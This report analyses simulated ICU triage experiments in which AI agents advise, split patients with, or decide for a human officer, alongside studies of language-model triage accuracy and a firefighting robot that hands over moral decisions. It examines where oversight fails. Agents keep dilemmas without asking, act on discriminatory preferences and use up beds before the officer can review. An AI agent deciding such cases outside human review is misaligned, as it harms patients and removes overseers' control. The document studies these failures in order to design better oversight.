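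TNO's patient card both described the patient, through survival estimates, and prescribed a bed. A card with only the estimates would have kept the part that the professionals valued most and required them to decide before learning what the agent favoured. A biased survival estimate could still mislead an officer, though. Nobody has reported testing this version in the triage simulation.

Van den Bosch and colleagues told participants in their 2021 experiment that the advice was based on preliminary data from early in the pandemic and might contain errors and inconsistencies. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) reports that such warnings reduce how much of an AI system's bias people adopt. Every participant in the 2021 experiment received the warning, so the experiment can't show how they would have behaved without it.

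Shaikh and Eppich (2026), in *The next frontier in healthcare simulation is human-AI teaming*, suggest training clinicians in simulations that contain deliberate AI errors, so they can practise overriding bad recommendations without harming anyone. They also want clinicians to be briefed beforehand on the system's role and known limits. For TNO's agent, that briefing would have included the ten lay raters. The training must also avoid undertrust, where clinicians reject useful advice. In the formula, a course that raises r will do harm if it also raises w too much.

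Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can remain alert to automation bias and override the output, according to *Beyond Automation* (2026). *Beyond Automation* argues that a clinician also needs enough knowledge, authority, time, information and independence to challenge a system. TNO's professionals had complete authority over the decision, but they were short of time and misunderstood where the advice came from.

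### Language models as advisers

Since 2024, much of the research has moved from small rule-based agents to language models, which can read a patient's notes and reply in ordinary prose. The studies below concern the urgency or treatment of individual patients when there is no shortage of beds. They provide evidence about how well an agent judges a patient's condition and how people use its advice, but not about who should get the last bed.

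Language models vary widely in triage accuracy. *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* (2026) cites earlier tests in which agreement between language models and human raters ranged from 0.125 to 0.899 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (2026), one of the largest comparisons, tested seven models on the records of 39,375 patients at a hospital in Thessaloniki. The two best, DeepSeek and Claude Sonnet 4, matched the physicians' urgency level for 61.7% of patients. The physicians' decisions served as the standard, so some mismatches may have been the physicians' errors.

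Newer models did better on a task that seems easier. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (2026) asked three models questions about respiratory complaints and compared the urgency they recommended with a level set in advance.

| Model | Exact match | Under-triage, all questions | Under-triage, high-risk questions |
|---|---|---|---|
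| ChatGPT-5.5 | 77.3% | 4.7% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 70.7% | 9.3% | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 | 63.3% | 13.3% | 22% |

All three underestimated urgency more often on the high-risk questions than overall. An officer relying on any of them would therefore most need to disagree with it in the cases where a mistake would do the most harm.

The advice sometimes improves people's decisions. In the 2025 trial *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, only 12% of physicians answered the first triage question correctly, by giving a full dose of aspirin and referring the patient to the emergency department. Another 26% would have asked the patient to come back in a week. Many of the improvements after AI assistance were on that question. *How large language model-powered conversational agents influence decision making* (2024) reports that advice also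 brought 49 lay people closer to the correct triage level. Less confident participants changed their answers more, which helps when the advice is right but also makes them the most likely to be misled by wrong advice.

*Augmentation or erosion?* raises the concern that fluent, assured language could make automation bias worse, though none of the studies it reviewed had tested this directly. In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (2025), however, lay people often ignored incorrect recommendations, especially from ChatGPT. Even when a dedicated symptom-checking app gave wrong advice, they kept their own correct answer in 21 of 29 cases. They became more accurate with the app but not with ChatGPT, so their scepticism may also have led them to reject some good advice.

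The 2026 pilot trial *Integrating Large Language Models Into Trauma Education for Medical Students* came closer to emergency work. It randomly gave some teams of students access to a language model during simulated trauma cases. The model did not make them faster or more accurate. In 3 of the 18 scenarios, every assisted team chose a wrong answer, while the unassisted teams gave varied and generally more accurate answers. The assisted teams often stopped to consult the model or read its output, talked less among themselves and frequently left the decision to it. Students in both groups became more confident.

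The teams used the model without any set procedure, and the observers suspected that badly worded questions caused some of the delays and errors. Some answers also appeared to contain factual mistakes, particularly in Finnish, though nobody checked these systematically. A better interface could reduce such problems, but officers would still have little time to use it for each patient. Time pressure kept TNO's professionals from reading most of their agent's explanations.

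## Turning a person's values into an agent's instructions

Before an agent can take over patients from the officer, rather than only advise, it needs information about what the officer would want for them. To get this, TNO's researchers asked each participant four short questions, about a patient's age, gender, family situation and profession, and converted the answers into numbers. The agent combined these with the severity of the patient's symptoms to get a score, which it used to assign beds. The seven professionals in 2020 and the 21 lay participants in 2021 worked with different versions of this rule.

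### Four questions

In the 2020 version, participants picked one of three answers for each characteristic. For age, they could give priority to patients above 60, patients below 60, or neither. The other questions offered the same kind of choice between patients with and without a medical profession, men and women, and patients with and without children. The professionals answered before the divided round, and the pre-instructed agent later used the same answers. Van der Waa and colleagues had designed the pre-instructed arrangement so that officers could revise their answers after each round and correct an agent whose decisions they disliked, but the professionals had only one round with that agent and so couldn't try revised answers.

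Van den Bosch and colleagues split each question in two for the 2021 experiment. Participants first said whether a characteristic should affect triage when intensive-care beds are scarce. Those who said yes then chose a direction, for example whether people under 60 should be more or less eligible for a bed than people over 60. Participants answered after the human-only round, when they had some experience of how patients differ, and the software immediately built each of them a personal agent.

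The family question compared married people who have children living at home with people who have no children at home, so a widow with three young children belongs to neither group.

### Two scoring rules

Both rules start with the symptoms, which count for 1 point if mild, 2 if moderate and 3 if severe. In 2020, each stated preference then added 0.25 for a patient who matched it and subtracted 0.25 for one who didn't:

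score = symptoms ± 0.25 for each stated preference

In 2021, the agent gave the patient a value between −1 and +1 on each of five factors and added the average to the symptoms:

score = symptoms + (age + profession + fitness + gender + marital status) / 5

| | 2020 rule | 2021 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Most that one preference can change the score | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| Fitness | Not counted | One of the five factors |
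| Participant has no preference | Nothing added | Guideline values for age and profession, zero for gender and marital status |
| Intensive care | 2.5 or more | 3 or more |
| Ward | 1.5 or more, below 2.5 | 2 or more, below 3 |
| Home | Below 1.5 | Below 2 |

In the 2021 rule, fitness runs from −1 (very low) through 0 (average) to +1 (very high). Gender and marital status count +1 if they match the participant's preference and −1 if they are the opposite. The guideline value for age is +1 up to 20, +0.5 up to 40, 0 up to 60, −0.5 up to 80, and −1 above that. The guideline value for profession is +1 for a health worker infected on duty and 0 for everyone else. If the type of bed indicated by the score is not available, the agent moves the patient down a level, from intensive care to the ward or from the ward to home.

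### The librarian and the nurse

Van den Bosch and colleagues illustrate the 2021 rule with two patients who have moderate symptoms and low fitness: a single 28-year-old male librarian and a married 62-year-old woman who works as a nurse in a nursing home. The participant in the example would prioritize older patients, women, married people and health workers.

The table shows how both scores are calculated. The last two columns show the results of the same rule for a participant who answered "no" to all four questions, assuming that the nurse caught the virus on duty.

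| | Librarian, example participant | Nurse, example participant | Librarian, no preferences | Nurse, no preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Profession | −1 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Fitness | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Gender | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Marital status | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | −4 | +3 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum divided by five | −0.8 | +0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Symptoms | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
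| **Score** | **1.2** | **2.6** | **2.0** | **2.0** |
| Destination | Home | Ward | Ward | Ward |

Under the example participant's preferences, the librarian goes home and the nurse gets a ward bed, although they are equally ill and fit. With no preferences, they score the same, and both go to the ward if it has two free beds. If the nurse caught the virus somewhere else, she loses her point for profession, her score drops to 1.8, and she goes home.

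The 2020 rule treats the pair differently. The example participant's preferences would put the librarian at 1.0 and send him home. They would put the nurse at 3.0 if she has children and at 2.5 if she has none, so either way she would get an intensive-care bed for moderate symptoms. If a participant had no preferences, both patients would again go to the ward, regardless of how the nurse became infected, because the rule then depends only on symptoms.

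### Small weights, large effects

Subtracting a fifth of a point from a symptom score of 2 or 3 is enough to change where a patient is treated. Moderate and severe symptoms score 2 and 3, which are exactly the 2021 thresholds for the ward and intensive care. With any negative priority, however small, a moderately ill patient is sent home and a severely ill one goes to the ward. A patient who scores 1.9 is sent home, as is one who scores 1.2.

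When the agent triages for a participant with no preferences, a 65-year-old of average fitness who is not a health worker has only one nonzero factor, age, which lowers the score by 0.1. With moderate symptoms, this patient scores 1.9 and goes home even if all six ward beds are empty. With severe symptoms, the patient scores 2.9 and goes to the ward even if intensive-care beds are free.

Positive priority has almost no effect. A severely ill patient qualifies for intensive care without it, and a moderately ill one needs the full +1, which requires the maximum score on all five factors. For a participant who favours the young, that patient would have to be a very fit health worker, married with children and no older than 20. In practice, a favoured characteristic can only offset an unfavourable one.

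The 2021 rule also weights fitness strangely, giving it the same range as gender even though fitness is a medical factor. For a participant who favours women, a very fit man and a very unfit woman rank equally if they are the same age and otherwise alike.

The 2020 rule has the opposite problem. Its thresholds lie halfway between the symptom scores, so a single preference never changes where a patient goes while beds are free, but several together can reverse the medical order. For example, a participant might favour women, parents and people under 60. Even with a bed free for each patient, the agent would then send a moderately ill 40-year-old mother, who scores 2.75, to intensive care and a severely ill, childless 70-year-old man, who scores 2.25, to the ward.

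### From tie-breaker to weight

Van den Bosch and colleagues wanted participants' views on how to choose between medically equal patients. The Dutch protocol likewise uses non-medical considerations only to break ties. But the scoring rules add participants' answers to every patient's score, so a view on breaking ties can outweigh a medical difference or deny someone an available bed.

The questions were also only about intensive care, but the agents applied the answers to the ward as well. The librarian in the example goes home because of what the participant thinks about intensive-care beds. The participant might have felt differently about ward beds, for which the protocol doesn't allow non-medical considerations.

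Participants were told to use their own values only in cases that the guidelines left open. But in the 2021 rule, a stated preference on age or profession replaces the guideline value for every patient, even where the guidelines are clear. The example participant's agent therefore favours the old over the young throughout, against the guidelines.

A "no" has less effect on the agent. If a participant says that age should play no part, the agent falls back on the guideline values, which are the same ones it uses for a participant who wants to favour the young. It therefore treats age the same way for both, although they gave opposite answers on whether age should count. In the example, the agent acting for the participant with no preferences gives the librarian a ward bed only because it credits him for being 28. Without that credit he would score 1.9 and go home. One could defend the fallback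 on the grounds that the guidelines bound everyone, but then it is hard to see why a participant who favours the old should be able to override them.

### Preferences that a hospital could not accept

Some of the answers would be discriminatory in real care. The Dutch protocol, issued by Federatie Medisch Specialisten and KNMG, forbids prioritizing patients by sex or personal relationships. Its drafters also considered an American scheme that put everyone under 50 in one age group, partly because people of that age often have jobs and care for others. They rejected it because it would attach value to a person's social status. Much the same objection applies to giving married parents priority.

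Dutch law sets a further test. Bollen and colleagues explain that the constitution guarantees equal treatment, and that any exception needs a reasonable and objective justification. The exception must serve a legitimate aim, be necessary and proportionate, and have no less drastic alternative. They thought priority for health workers could meet these conditions during the pandemic, but still wanted parliament to put it into law. It is hard to think of an aim that would justify moving men ahead of women in the queue for intensive care.

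TNO built the questionnaire for an experiment on whether people can get an agent to follow their values, so it made sense to allow values that conflict with the rules. A hospital would have to restrict the options. One advantage of writing preferences down is that a hospital supervisor can read "men: −1" in an agent's settings before the first patient arrives, whereas a physician who quietly favours women leaves no such record. But an agent applies a discriminatory instruction to every patient, while a physician may hesitate when facing the actual person.

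### What the questions miss

Participants could say which way a characteristic should count but not how much. A participant who cared much more about age than about profession would still get an agent that weighted most age differences half as heavily as a difference in profession. The designers chose those weights, and nobody asked the participants whether they agreed.

Participants also did not have to trade one consideration off against another. The guidelines leave open the choice between a fit older patient and an unfit younger one, but the scoring rule settles it. If both patients are severely ill and the participant has no preferences, a very fit man of 70 scores 3.1 and goes to intensive care, while a very unfit man of 28 scores 2.9 and goes to the ward. An agent that treats them this way is following the designers' arithmetic, because the participant never said how to weigh fitness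 against age.

The age question has a similar gap, because participants chose only between people over and under 60, and the agent turned that answer into five steps. Someone who favours the under-60s may see no reason to put a patient of 18 ahead of one of 30, but the agent ranks the 18-year-old higher. It also gives no credit for age to a patient of 55, who is in the group that person favours.

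The questions also left out planning, so participants could not tell the agent to hold back an intensive-care bed for a later patient. The rule accounts for beds only when they run out. It sometimes leaves an intensive-care bed empty by sending a severely ill patient with a slightly negative priority to the ward, but it does this whether or not more patients are coming. It also tends to withhold beds from the wrong patients. Holding a bed back makes sense when the patient is fit enough to manage on the ward, but the agent's score gives fitter patients higher priority for intensive care.

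Finally, participants answered in the abstract, ticking boxes about married people and people over 60 with no patient in front of them and nothing at stake. Van den Bosch and colleagues cite research on the role of emotion in moral judgement, and they regret not asking the questions as part of an experience that would evoke emotion.

### The researchers' doubts

The doubts arose because Van den Bosch and colleagues found no relationship, in any of the four arrangements, between whether patients had the characteristics a participant favoured and how much care they received. They considered that participants might have had no moral beliefs about these characteristics, or that the patient cards were too abstract to make them think in moral terms. They eventually concluded that the problem was asking people directly, which was easy but did not prompt the deep reflection needed to learn what someone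 values. They suggested using dialogue instead, or situations in which people reveal their preferences by making decisions. The second is closer to what DARPA's programme later did.

That explanation is plausible for the rounds in which participants made the decisions, but it does not fit the pre-instructed round. There the agent applied the answers by formula, so even careless answers should have had a detectable effect. The measure is probably part of the problem. It counted sending a favoured patient to intensive care as consistent with the participant's values, to the ward as unrelated and home as inconsistent. Almost any sensible rule would send a favoured patient with mild symptoms home, and the measure would count this as inconsistent. Positive priority also had only a weak effect in the 2021 rule, which would make a preference even harder to detect.

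Better questions might not be enough, because the answers still have to become a formula. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), a qualitative study of kidney allocation, questions whether people have stable moral preferences that fit a well-defined utility function, a formula that scores each option by how much the person values it. Some participants changed opinions they had expressed earlier. TNO's score is a simple utility function.

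Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) point out in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* that researchers usually survey each person's moral views just once, which is reasonable only if the answers hold steady. TNO's lay participants gave their answers after one round of triage, with three more to go. If they later changed their minds, for example after watching a patient die, they had no way to tell the agent.

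Some of the seven professionals in the 2020 study noticed that the agent was following their questionnaire answers, but van der Waa and colleagues report that none of them felt they had controlled the agent through those answers.

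## The agent and the human divide the patients

In the divided arrangement, the agent triages the routine patients using the officer's questionnaire answers and passes moral dilemmas to the officer, who should then have more time for them. This works only if the agent can recognize the dilemmas.

### Recognising a dilemma without resolving it

When two patients need the last intensive-care bed, the agent in van der Waa and colleagues' design only has to recognize the dilemma. It then gives both patients to the officer and continues with the others. If a third patient needs intensive care before another bed comes free, the agent gives that patient to the officer too. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023) calls this "a light form of moral agency". It can be useful even though the technology for machines that make moral decisions themselves is still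 at an early stage.

The agent should also explain the division. Van der Waa and colleagues recommend contrastive explanations, which show the officer why one patient raises a moral question and another does not. They also warn that officers may feel in control because they can change the division, yet have too little time to check it properly.

TNO's agents had no general idea of what makes a choice moral. They looked for signs of a dilemma in the patients' scores and in the number of free beds. In the 2020 version, the agent passed two patients to the officer if they had exactly the same score and only one bed was available. Van den Bosch and colleagues used two triggers in 2021:

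- If several patients have scores within 0.5 of each other, the agent redirects them to the officer.
- If a patient has to get less care than the score calls for, because the right kind of bed is full, the agent alerts the officer, who can take the patient over.

These triggers help resolve the sources' disagreement over who divides the patients. In the abstract of the 2025 paper, the human does, but under the triggers, which come from an appendix to the same paper, the agent makes the first move, as in the 2021 design. The appendix is probably the better guide to what participants worked with, because it sets out the software's rules in detail. The difference matters when a dilemma goes unnoticed. An officer who hands a patient to the agent has at least made a choice about that patient, but if the agent divides the patients, it may keep one whose card the officer never opened.

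### Testing the trigger on the librarian and the nurse

The librarian and the nurse from the scoring example have equally severe symptoms and are equally unfit. The table applies the 2021 rule to them for officers with different preferences, assuming both are waiting at the same time. The nurse caught the virus on duty unless the table states otherwise.

| Officer's stated preferences | Librarian | Nurse | Gap | Who decides |
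|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 | Officer |
| None, and the nurse caught the virus elsewhere | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.2 | Officer |
| Women | 1.8 | 2.2 | 0.4 | Officer |
| Women and married people | 1.6 | 2.4 | 0.8 | Agent |
| Women, married people, older people and health workers | 1.2 | 2.6 | 1.4 | Agent |

With no social preferences, the scores tie and the officer decides. With all four preferences, the scores differ by 1.4, so the agent treats the pair as routine, sends the librarian home and gives the nurse a ward bed. The two patients do not differ medically in any row, so the gap comes entirely from social factors.

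Close scores show only that the formula gives no patient a clear lead. A choice can be morally difficult even when one patient does have a clear lead, especially if that lead comes from sex and marital status. In the last two rows the officer's values decide the outcome, which makes the decision morally salient in TNO's own sense. The fourth row is the biggest problem for the rule, because the agent acts on two preferences that the Dutch protocol forbids, and does so without asking.

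The questionnaire did not measure how strongly officers held each preference or ask about ward beds. This weakens the argument that the agent is sparing officers an easy decision they have in effect already made by stating their preferences. An officer who ticked a box about married people might still hesitate over this particular librarian, but under the rule may never read his card. As an officer states more preferences, the scores can move further apart and fewer cases may come back to the officer for review.

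The 2020 trigger was even easier to switch off, because a single preference could break an exact tie. If a man and a woman were otherwise alike and both needed the last bed, an agent whose officer favoured women would give it to the woman without consulting anyone.

The 2021 rule also makes the opposite mistake of referring patients to the officer when no choice between them is needed. As the appendix states it, the first trigger doesn't depend on whether beds are short, so two moderately ill patients who both score 2.0 go to the officer even if all six ward beds are empty. If the officer has no social preferences, only age, fitness and infection on duty can separate patients with the same symptoms, and the gap between their scores will seldom exceed 0.5. Such an officer could get back much of the work that the agent was supposed to take over.

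### An alert that comes too late

The two triggers can also miss a dilemma because patients arrive one after another. Suppose one intensive-care bed is left and the only patient waiting is severely ill, 50 years old and of average fitness. If the officer has no preferences, the patient scores 3.0 and the agent assigns the bed. Neither trigger applies, because no other patient has a similar score and the patient gets the care that the score calls for.

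A minute later, a second patient with the same score arrives. The agent now has to offer less care than the score calls for, so it alerts the officer. By then the officer can only choose between sending the patient to the ward and sending them home. The agent already made the harder decision, whether to use the last bed or hold it back, when it handled the first patient.

Van der Waa and colleagues counted choosing who gets the last bed as a morally salient decision in their simulation. A trigger based on the number of free beds would identify this decision. For example, the agent could pass every candidate for the last intensive-care bed to the officer, whatever the scores. This would interrupt the officer more often, but when the decision could still make a difference.

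Van den Bosch and colleagues warn that separating easy tasks from difficult ones in advance "may be more difficult than it seems". They don't report how many patients each trigger sent to the officer, so readers can't tell how often these failures occurred. Guideline compliance was highest in the divided round of their experiment, but that doesn't show that the agent passed the right cases to the officer.

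### What the professionals noticed

The health professionals tried the 2020 version in their third round. They found the work faster than in the advice round and liked that. Dividing the patients also helped them concentrate on their own. One professional deliberately left patients with the agent so that those patients would get care sooner. This made sense because patients in the simulation deteriorate while they wait.

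All of them said they trusted the agent with its share of the patients. They generally said they understood and accepted its reasons for keeping certain patients, and one pointed out that its decisions followed from the questionnaire answers. But two said reading the explanations took too long, so they left the agent's patients where they were without checking. Four made little use of the explanations, although everyone called them important when the interviewer asked.

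Most found it difficult to keep track of the patients and beds (five agreed, one of them completely). They felt they had to watch the agent's patients as well as their own, because every bed the agent filled was one they could no longer use. The agent might assign the last intensive-care bed while an officer was still deciding about a severely ill patient. Three said explicitly that following the agent while caring for their own patients often put them under too much pressure to exercise adequate control.

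The agent and the officer divide the patients but share the beds. A hospital could divide the beds too, but the agent might then have an empty bed while the officer turned someone away.

Two professionals did not feel this pressure because they had seen the agent act in line with their values. They relied on it and gained time for their own patients. The promised time savings therefore went mainly to those who stopped watching the agent closely. This was wise only if the agent kept the right patients, and the scoring rule gives reason to doubt that it always did.

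The paper's counts for this round need some caution because they cover seven professionals, five who struggled and two who did not, even though one of the seven missed the round because of the technical fault. The paper does not explain the discrepancy.

The professionals rated their responsibility for the patients' well-being at 4.16 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.58 in the advice round. An average of 4.16 fits six answers that total 25, and the same six people's individual answers in the advice round total 27 or 28. The drop is therefore two or three points across six people, and tiredness or the fixed order of the rounds could account for it.

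The interviews are more informative on this point than the averages. Van der Waa and colleagues conclude that the professionals felt responsible only for their own decisions, not for all of the team's. This is a problem for meaningful human control because if the officer feels answerable only for their own eight patients, nobody feels answerable for the eight the agent handles.

All of the professionals valued being able to overrule the agent's division of the patients and said it added to their sense of control. The study does not report how often they overruled it. Four were interested in using the arrangement in the future, particularly once the agent was "more mature". They wanted to combine it with the agent from the advice round, so that one agent would both supply survival estimates and make some of the decisions.

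### A firefighting robot that passes on decisions

A larger experiment tested how people respond when an agent divides moral decisions with them. Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025), in *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, had 72 participants supervise a simulated firefighting robot that searched a burning building with 14 offices for victims. The robot and the participant faced four kinds of decision:

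- whether to keep searching for victims or switch to fighting the fire
- whether to put out a fire first or evacuate the mildly injured people beside it
- whether to send firefighters in to find the source of the fire
- whether to send firefighters in to rescue a critically injured victim

This robot did not look for close scores. It estimated directly how morally sensitive people would consider each decision. Experts from the Rotterdam fire brigade suggested the relevant features of a fire, and 54 other people rated the sensitivity of different situations from 0 to 6. The researchers fitted a formula to the ratings for each kind of decision. For sending a firefighter in to rescue a victim, it is:

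sensitivity = 6.47 − 0.050 × minutes until the building may collapse − 1.91 if the temperature is below the safety limit − 0.48 if the victim is close to the source of the fire

Each participant worked with two versions of the robot. The cautious version handed over decisions with a predicted sensitivity above 3.5, and the autonomous version only those above 5.0. The researchers chose these limits because the raters' comfort with an agent making the decision turned negative at about 4.2. They acknowledge that there is no objectively correct limit.

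Suppose the victim is far from the source of the fire. With an hour left and the temperature below the safety limit, the prediction is 1.56, and both versions decide for themselves. With 40 minutes left and the temperature above the limit, the prediction is 4.47, and only the cautious version hands the decision over. With 20 minutes left and the same temperature, the prediction is 5.47, and both versions hand it over. Participants could always take a decision back or return one to the robot.

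A triage agent could use the same method. If raters considered sending a librarian home to give a nurse the bed highly sensitive, the agent would call the officer even when its own formula strongly favoured the nurse. The agent would thus judge how difficult a case is separately from who should get the bed. Its estimate of difficulty would still reflect what the raters considered sensitive, and an officer might see other problems.

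### More involvement and more explanation

The cautious robot left 71% of decisions to the participants and the autonomous one left 19%, but only 38 of the 72 participants noticed the difference. Of those 38, 22 preferred the cautious robot, 11 preferred the autonomous one and five had no preference.

Participants trusted the cautious robot more on moral matters, rating it 5.81 on a scale from 0 to 7, compared with 5.44 for the other robot. They also agreed with its division more and overrode it less. Their ratings of the two robots' competence did not differ significantly, and the robots rescued similar shares of the victims.

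Verhagen and colleagues also gave each participant a score for meaningful human control, based on the weakest of several measures, including whether participants understood the situation and the robot and whether they stepped in when they should have. The average was 51% with the cautious robot and 47% with the autonomous one. The difference was statistically significant but small, and it was partly a result of the scoring method. A participant who never stepped in would have made no mistakes on the intervention measure with the cautious robot, but would have missed every decision with a sensitivity between 4.2 and 5.0 with the autonomous one.

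Many participants did miss them, on average taking over only 27% of the decisions in that range, although the researchers considered these too sensitive for the robot. The TNO professionals valued the power to overrule the agent, but this result suggests that people may leave most such decisions alone even when they can step in. Nearly half of the participants had not noticed how much their two robots differed, so a busy officer probably can't be relied on to spot a single dilemma that the agent had wrongly kept.

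The experiment also compared three kinds of explanation, and each participant saw only one. Every message described the situation, the options, the predicted sensitivity and who would decide. One group saw only this information, another also saw how much each feature had raised or lowered the prediction, and the last also saw the possible good and bad consequences of both options.

Participants who saw the consequences took more decisions back from the robot than those in the other groups. With the autonomous robot, they did so increasingly often as the sensitivity rose above about 4.1, but the other groups did not. One participant said that "an agent should not make highly sensitive decisions". Overall, the kind of explanation was weakly associated with people's interventions (Cramér's V = 0.086, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one). The explanations did not significantly affect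 trust or the overall control score.

Still, the result suggests that an officer with only a few seconds would be better off reading a short warning that the agent is about to send a severely ill patient to the ward than a list of characteristics showing how the agent classified the case. The warning shows what is at stake if the officer does nothing, though neither message helps an officer who has no time to read it.

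The firefighting task differs from triage in ways that limit the comparison. Its moral difficulty came largely from weighing the victims' safety against the risk to firefighters. Participants did not have to choose which victims would go without a scarce bed, and most of them rescued everyone. Nor did they have to watch a robot use up beds that their own patients needed, which was the main complaint of the professionals in the triage study. The robot also followed firefighting guidelines and used other people's ratings of sensitivity, so its decisions did not depend on the participant's social preferences. The participants came from the researchers' university and personal contacts, and all but four said they were under 35.

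## The agent decides for every patient after being instructed

In the pre-instructed arrangement, the officer answers the questions about patients' characteristics beforehand, and the agent uses those answers to triage all sixteen patients, including the difficult cases. The officer watches but cannot change any decision. The agent therefore no longer needs to recognise dilemmas, but it has to resolve all of them itself.

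### One round from start to finish

The steps below combine the 2020 and 2021 versions.

1. The officer answers the four questions about age, profession, gender and family.
2. The software turns the answers into points that raise or lower each patient's symptom score.
3. A patient arrives, and the agent calculates the score.
4. The agent waits for a fixed time, then compares the score with its thresholds and assigns intensive care, a ward bed or treatment at home.
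5. If the right kind of bed is full, the patient gets the next level down.
6. The officer can ask for an explanation, which lists the characteristics that counted most. An officer who dislikes the decision can only remember to change the answers before the next round.

The table shows an invented round under the 2021 rule. Every patient is 50 years old, nobody caught the virus at work, and the officer has stated no preferences, so only symptoms and fitness affect the scores. No beds become free during the round.

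| Arrival | Patient | Score | Care the score calls for | Care the patient gets | Beds left (intensive care / ward) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Severe, very fit | 3.2 | Intensive care | Intensive care | 2 / 6 |
| 2 | Severe, average fitness | 3.0 | Intensive care | Intensive care | 1 / 6 |
| 3 | Moderate, average fitness | 2.0 | Ward | Ward | 1 / 5 |
| 4 | Severe, fit | 3.1 | Intensive care | Intensive care | 0 / 5 |
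| 5 | Severe, average fitness | 3.0 | Intensive care | Ward | 0 / 4 |
| 6 to 9 | Four patients, all moderate, average fitness | 2.0 | Ward | Ward | 0 / 0 |
| 10 | Severe, average fitness | 3.0 | Intensive care | Home | 0 / 0 |

The published rule doesn't cover a severely ill patient who arrives when intensive care and the ward are both full and home is the only place left. The tenth patient is as ill as the second and sicker than five of the people in ward beds, but goes home because the others arrived earlier. The remaining six patients will also go home, whatever their condition.

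The agent does not reserve beds for later patients, so it gives one to the first patient, who is very fit. An officer might have saved that bed for someone weaker.

Order of arrival played an even more explicit role in the 2020 version, where van der Waa and colleagues had the agent give the last free bed to whichever of two patients with the same score came first. Ties must have been easy to produce. If an officer had no preferences, every severely ill patient scored exactly 3 regardless of fitness, so a very unfit patient could get the last bed ahead of a fit one by arriving first. In the divided arrangement, the agent instead treated such a tie as a moral dilemma and called the officer.

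### The case for letting the agent decide

When an officer decides more slowly than patients arrive, each new patient waits longer than the last. Suppose patients arrive every 30 seconds and the officer needs 40 seconds for each. The first patient gets a decision after 40 seconds, but the sixteenth waits 190 seconds. An agent that takes five seconds per patient finishes before the next one arrives, so no queue forms.

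The officer also only has to watch the agent, and has no patients of their own to neglect. In the divided round, the professionals struggled to care for their share of the patients while watching the agent use up the beds.

*Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* gives three reasons why armed forces want machines that can act without a human at the controls. The connection may fail, events may move too fast, or there may be too many machines for the operators. The chapter also describes a scenario in which three soldiers and five robots search for victims after an explosion in a block of flats. In some variations, a robot helps with triage or loses its connection to the soldiers.

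Eight soldiers walked through this scenario in virtual reality. Some said that control was important but shouldn't require them to approve many of the robot's actions. The researchers saw giving the robot instructions beforehand as one way to reduce the number of approvals. But the soldiers also said that not knowing what the robot was doing out of sight weakened their sense of control, and they wouldn't have gotten that information by giving better instructions.

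TNO's simulated hospital had no connection problems, so the argument for using the arrangement there depends on time. Instructing an agent beforehand can also give people more time to think. A hospital could spend weeks discussing a question that an officer would otherwise have to settle in seconds. TNO's participants didn't get this benefit because they answered the questions between two rounds of triage.

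### How the professionals reacted

All seven professionals found the round uncomfortable and disliked being unable to overrule the agent. One, who had no role in the decisions, said, "I do not feel part of a team." Four had little motivation to supervise, which they blamed on stress and the difficulty of keeping an overview.

The agent's speed overwhelmed all seven participants. Two seldom read the explanations, and one of these said, "If I read one explanation, I miss out on three other patients". The other five read them. These five gave an average of 3.67 out of 5, according to the paper, when asked whether the explanations helped them understand the reasons behind decisions, but five whole-number answers cannot produce that average. All seven felt they learned more from watching the agent than from reading.

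The agent's speed was partly a design choice, since it waited for a fixed time before each decision. The paper doesn't give the length of the wait. A longer wait would have made the agent easier to follow, but patients would have deteriorated in the meantime.

Two professionals said the agent had followed their answers, and three said they understood its reasoning. One added that understanding it didn't mean always agreeing with its decisions. Yet none of them felt answering the questions had given them control. If four questions capture only part of what a person cares about, some disagreement with the agent's decisions is to be expected.

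The professionals also felt less responsible for the patients than in the other two rounds with an agent. Van der Waa and colleagues had told them to stay critical because they were responsible for the agent's behaviour. The researchers worry that people who don't feel responsible will lack the motivation to exercise control, and suggest that agents could encourage them to stay involved.

But the professionals had no control during the round, so they may have judged their position correctly. Reminding them of their responsibility without giving them power over the agent's decisions would only make them scapegoats.

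Six of the seven liked this arrangement least. The seventh favoured it, but only if the officer could overrule the agent, which would make it a different arrangement. All seven objected to having no power to intervene, and tiredness at the end of a long session wouldn't explain that.

### Whether instruction counts as control

Under van der Waa and colleagues' definition, a team can be under meaningful human control even if the agent takes all the team's actions. Those actions must fit the guidelines and the human's values, and the human must feel in control, for example after instructing the agent and seeing it comply. The professionals did not feel in control, so the arrangement did not meet the definition.

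Van den Bosch and colleagues point out, however, that feeling in control is different from having control. In the advice round, the professionals felt in control although many of them took the agent's disagreement as a sign to change their decision. An officer could also feel powerless while an agent did exactly what they wanted. The interviews therefore cannot show whether instructing an agent gives a person real control over it.

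*Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* argues that it can, starting from how armies already work. A commander plans a mission, another officer briefs the soldiers, and the soldiers carry it out. Each controls part of the result at a different time. The chapter calls control before a moral problem arises "prior control" and control during it "realtime control". People exercising realtime control know more about the situation but may have no time to think. With prior control they have more time but must rely on what they can predict.

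A machine can also carry out a moral decision without making one. When a guided torpedo hits its target, the people who launched it made the moral decision. A naval mine that explodes when it recognises the sound of a certain ship is a harder case, and an unmanned vessel that attacks anything it classifies as a threat is harder still. The chapter places such machines on a spectrum by how much freedom they have to interpret their orders, and treats the boundary as a matter of expert judgement.

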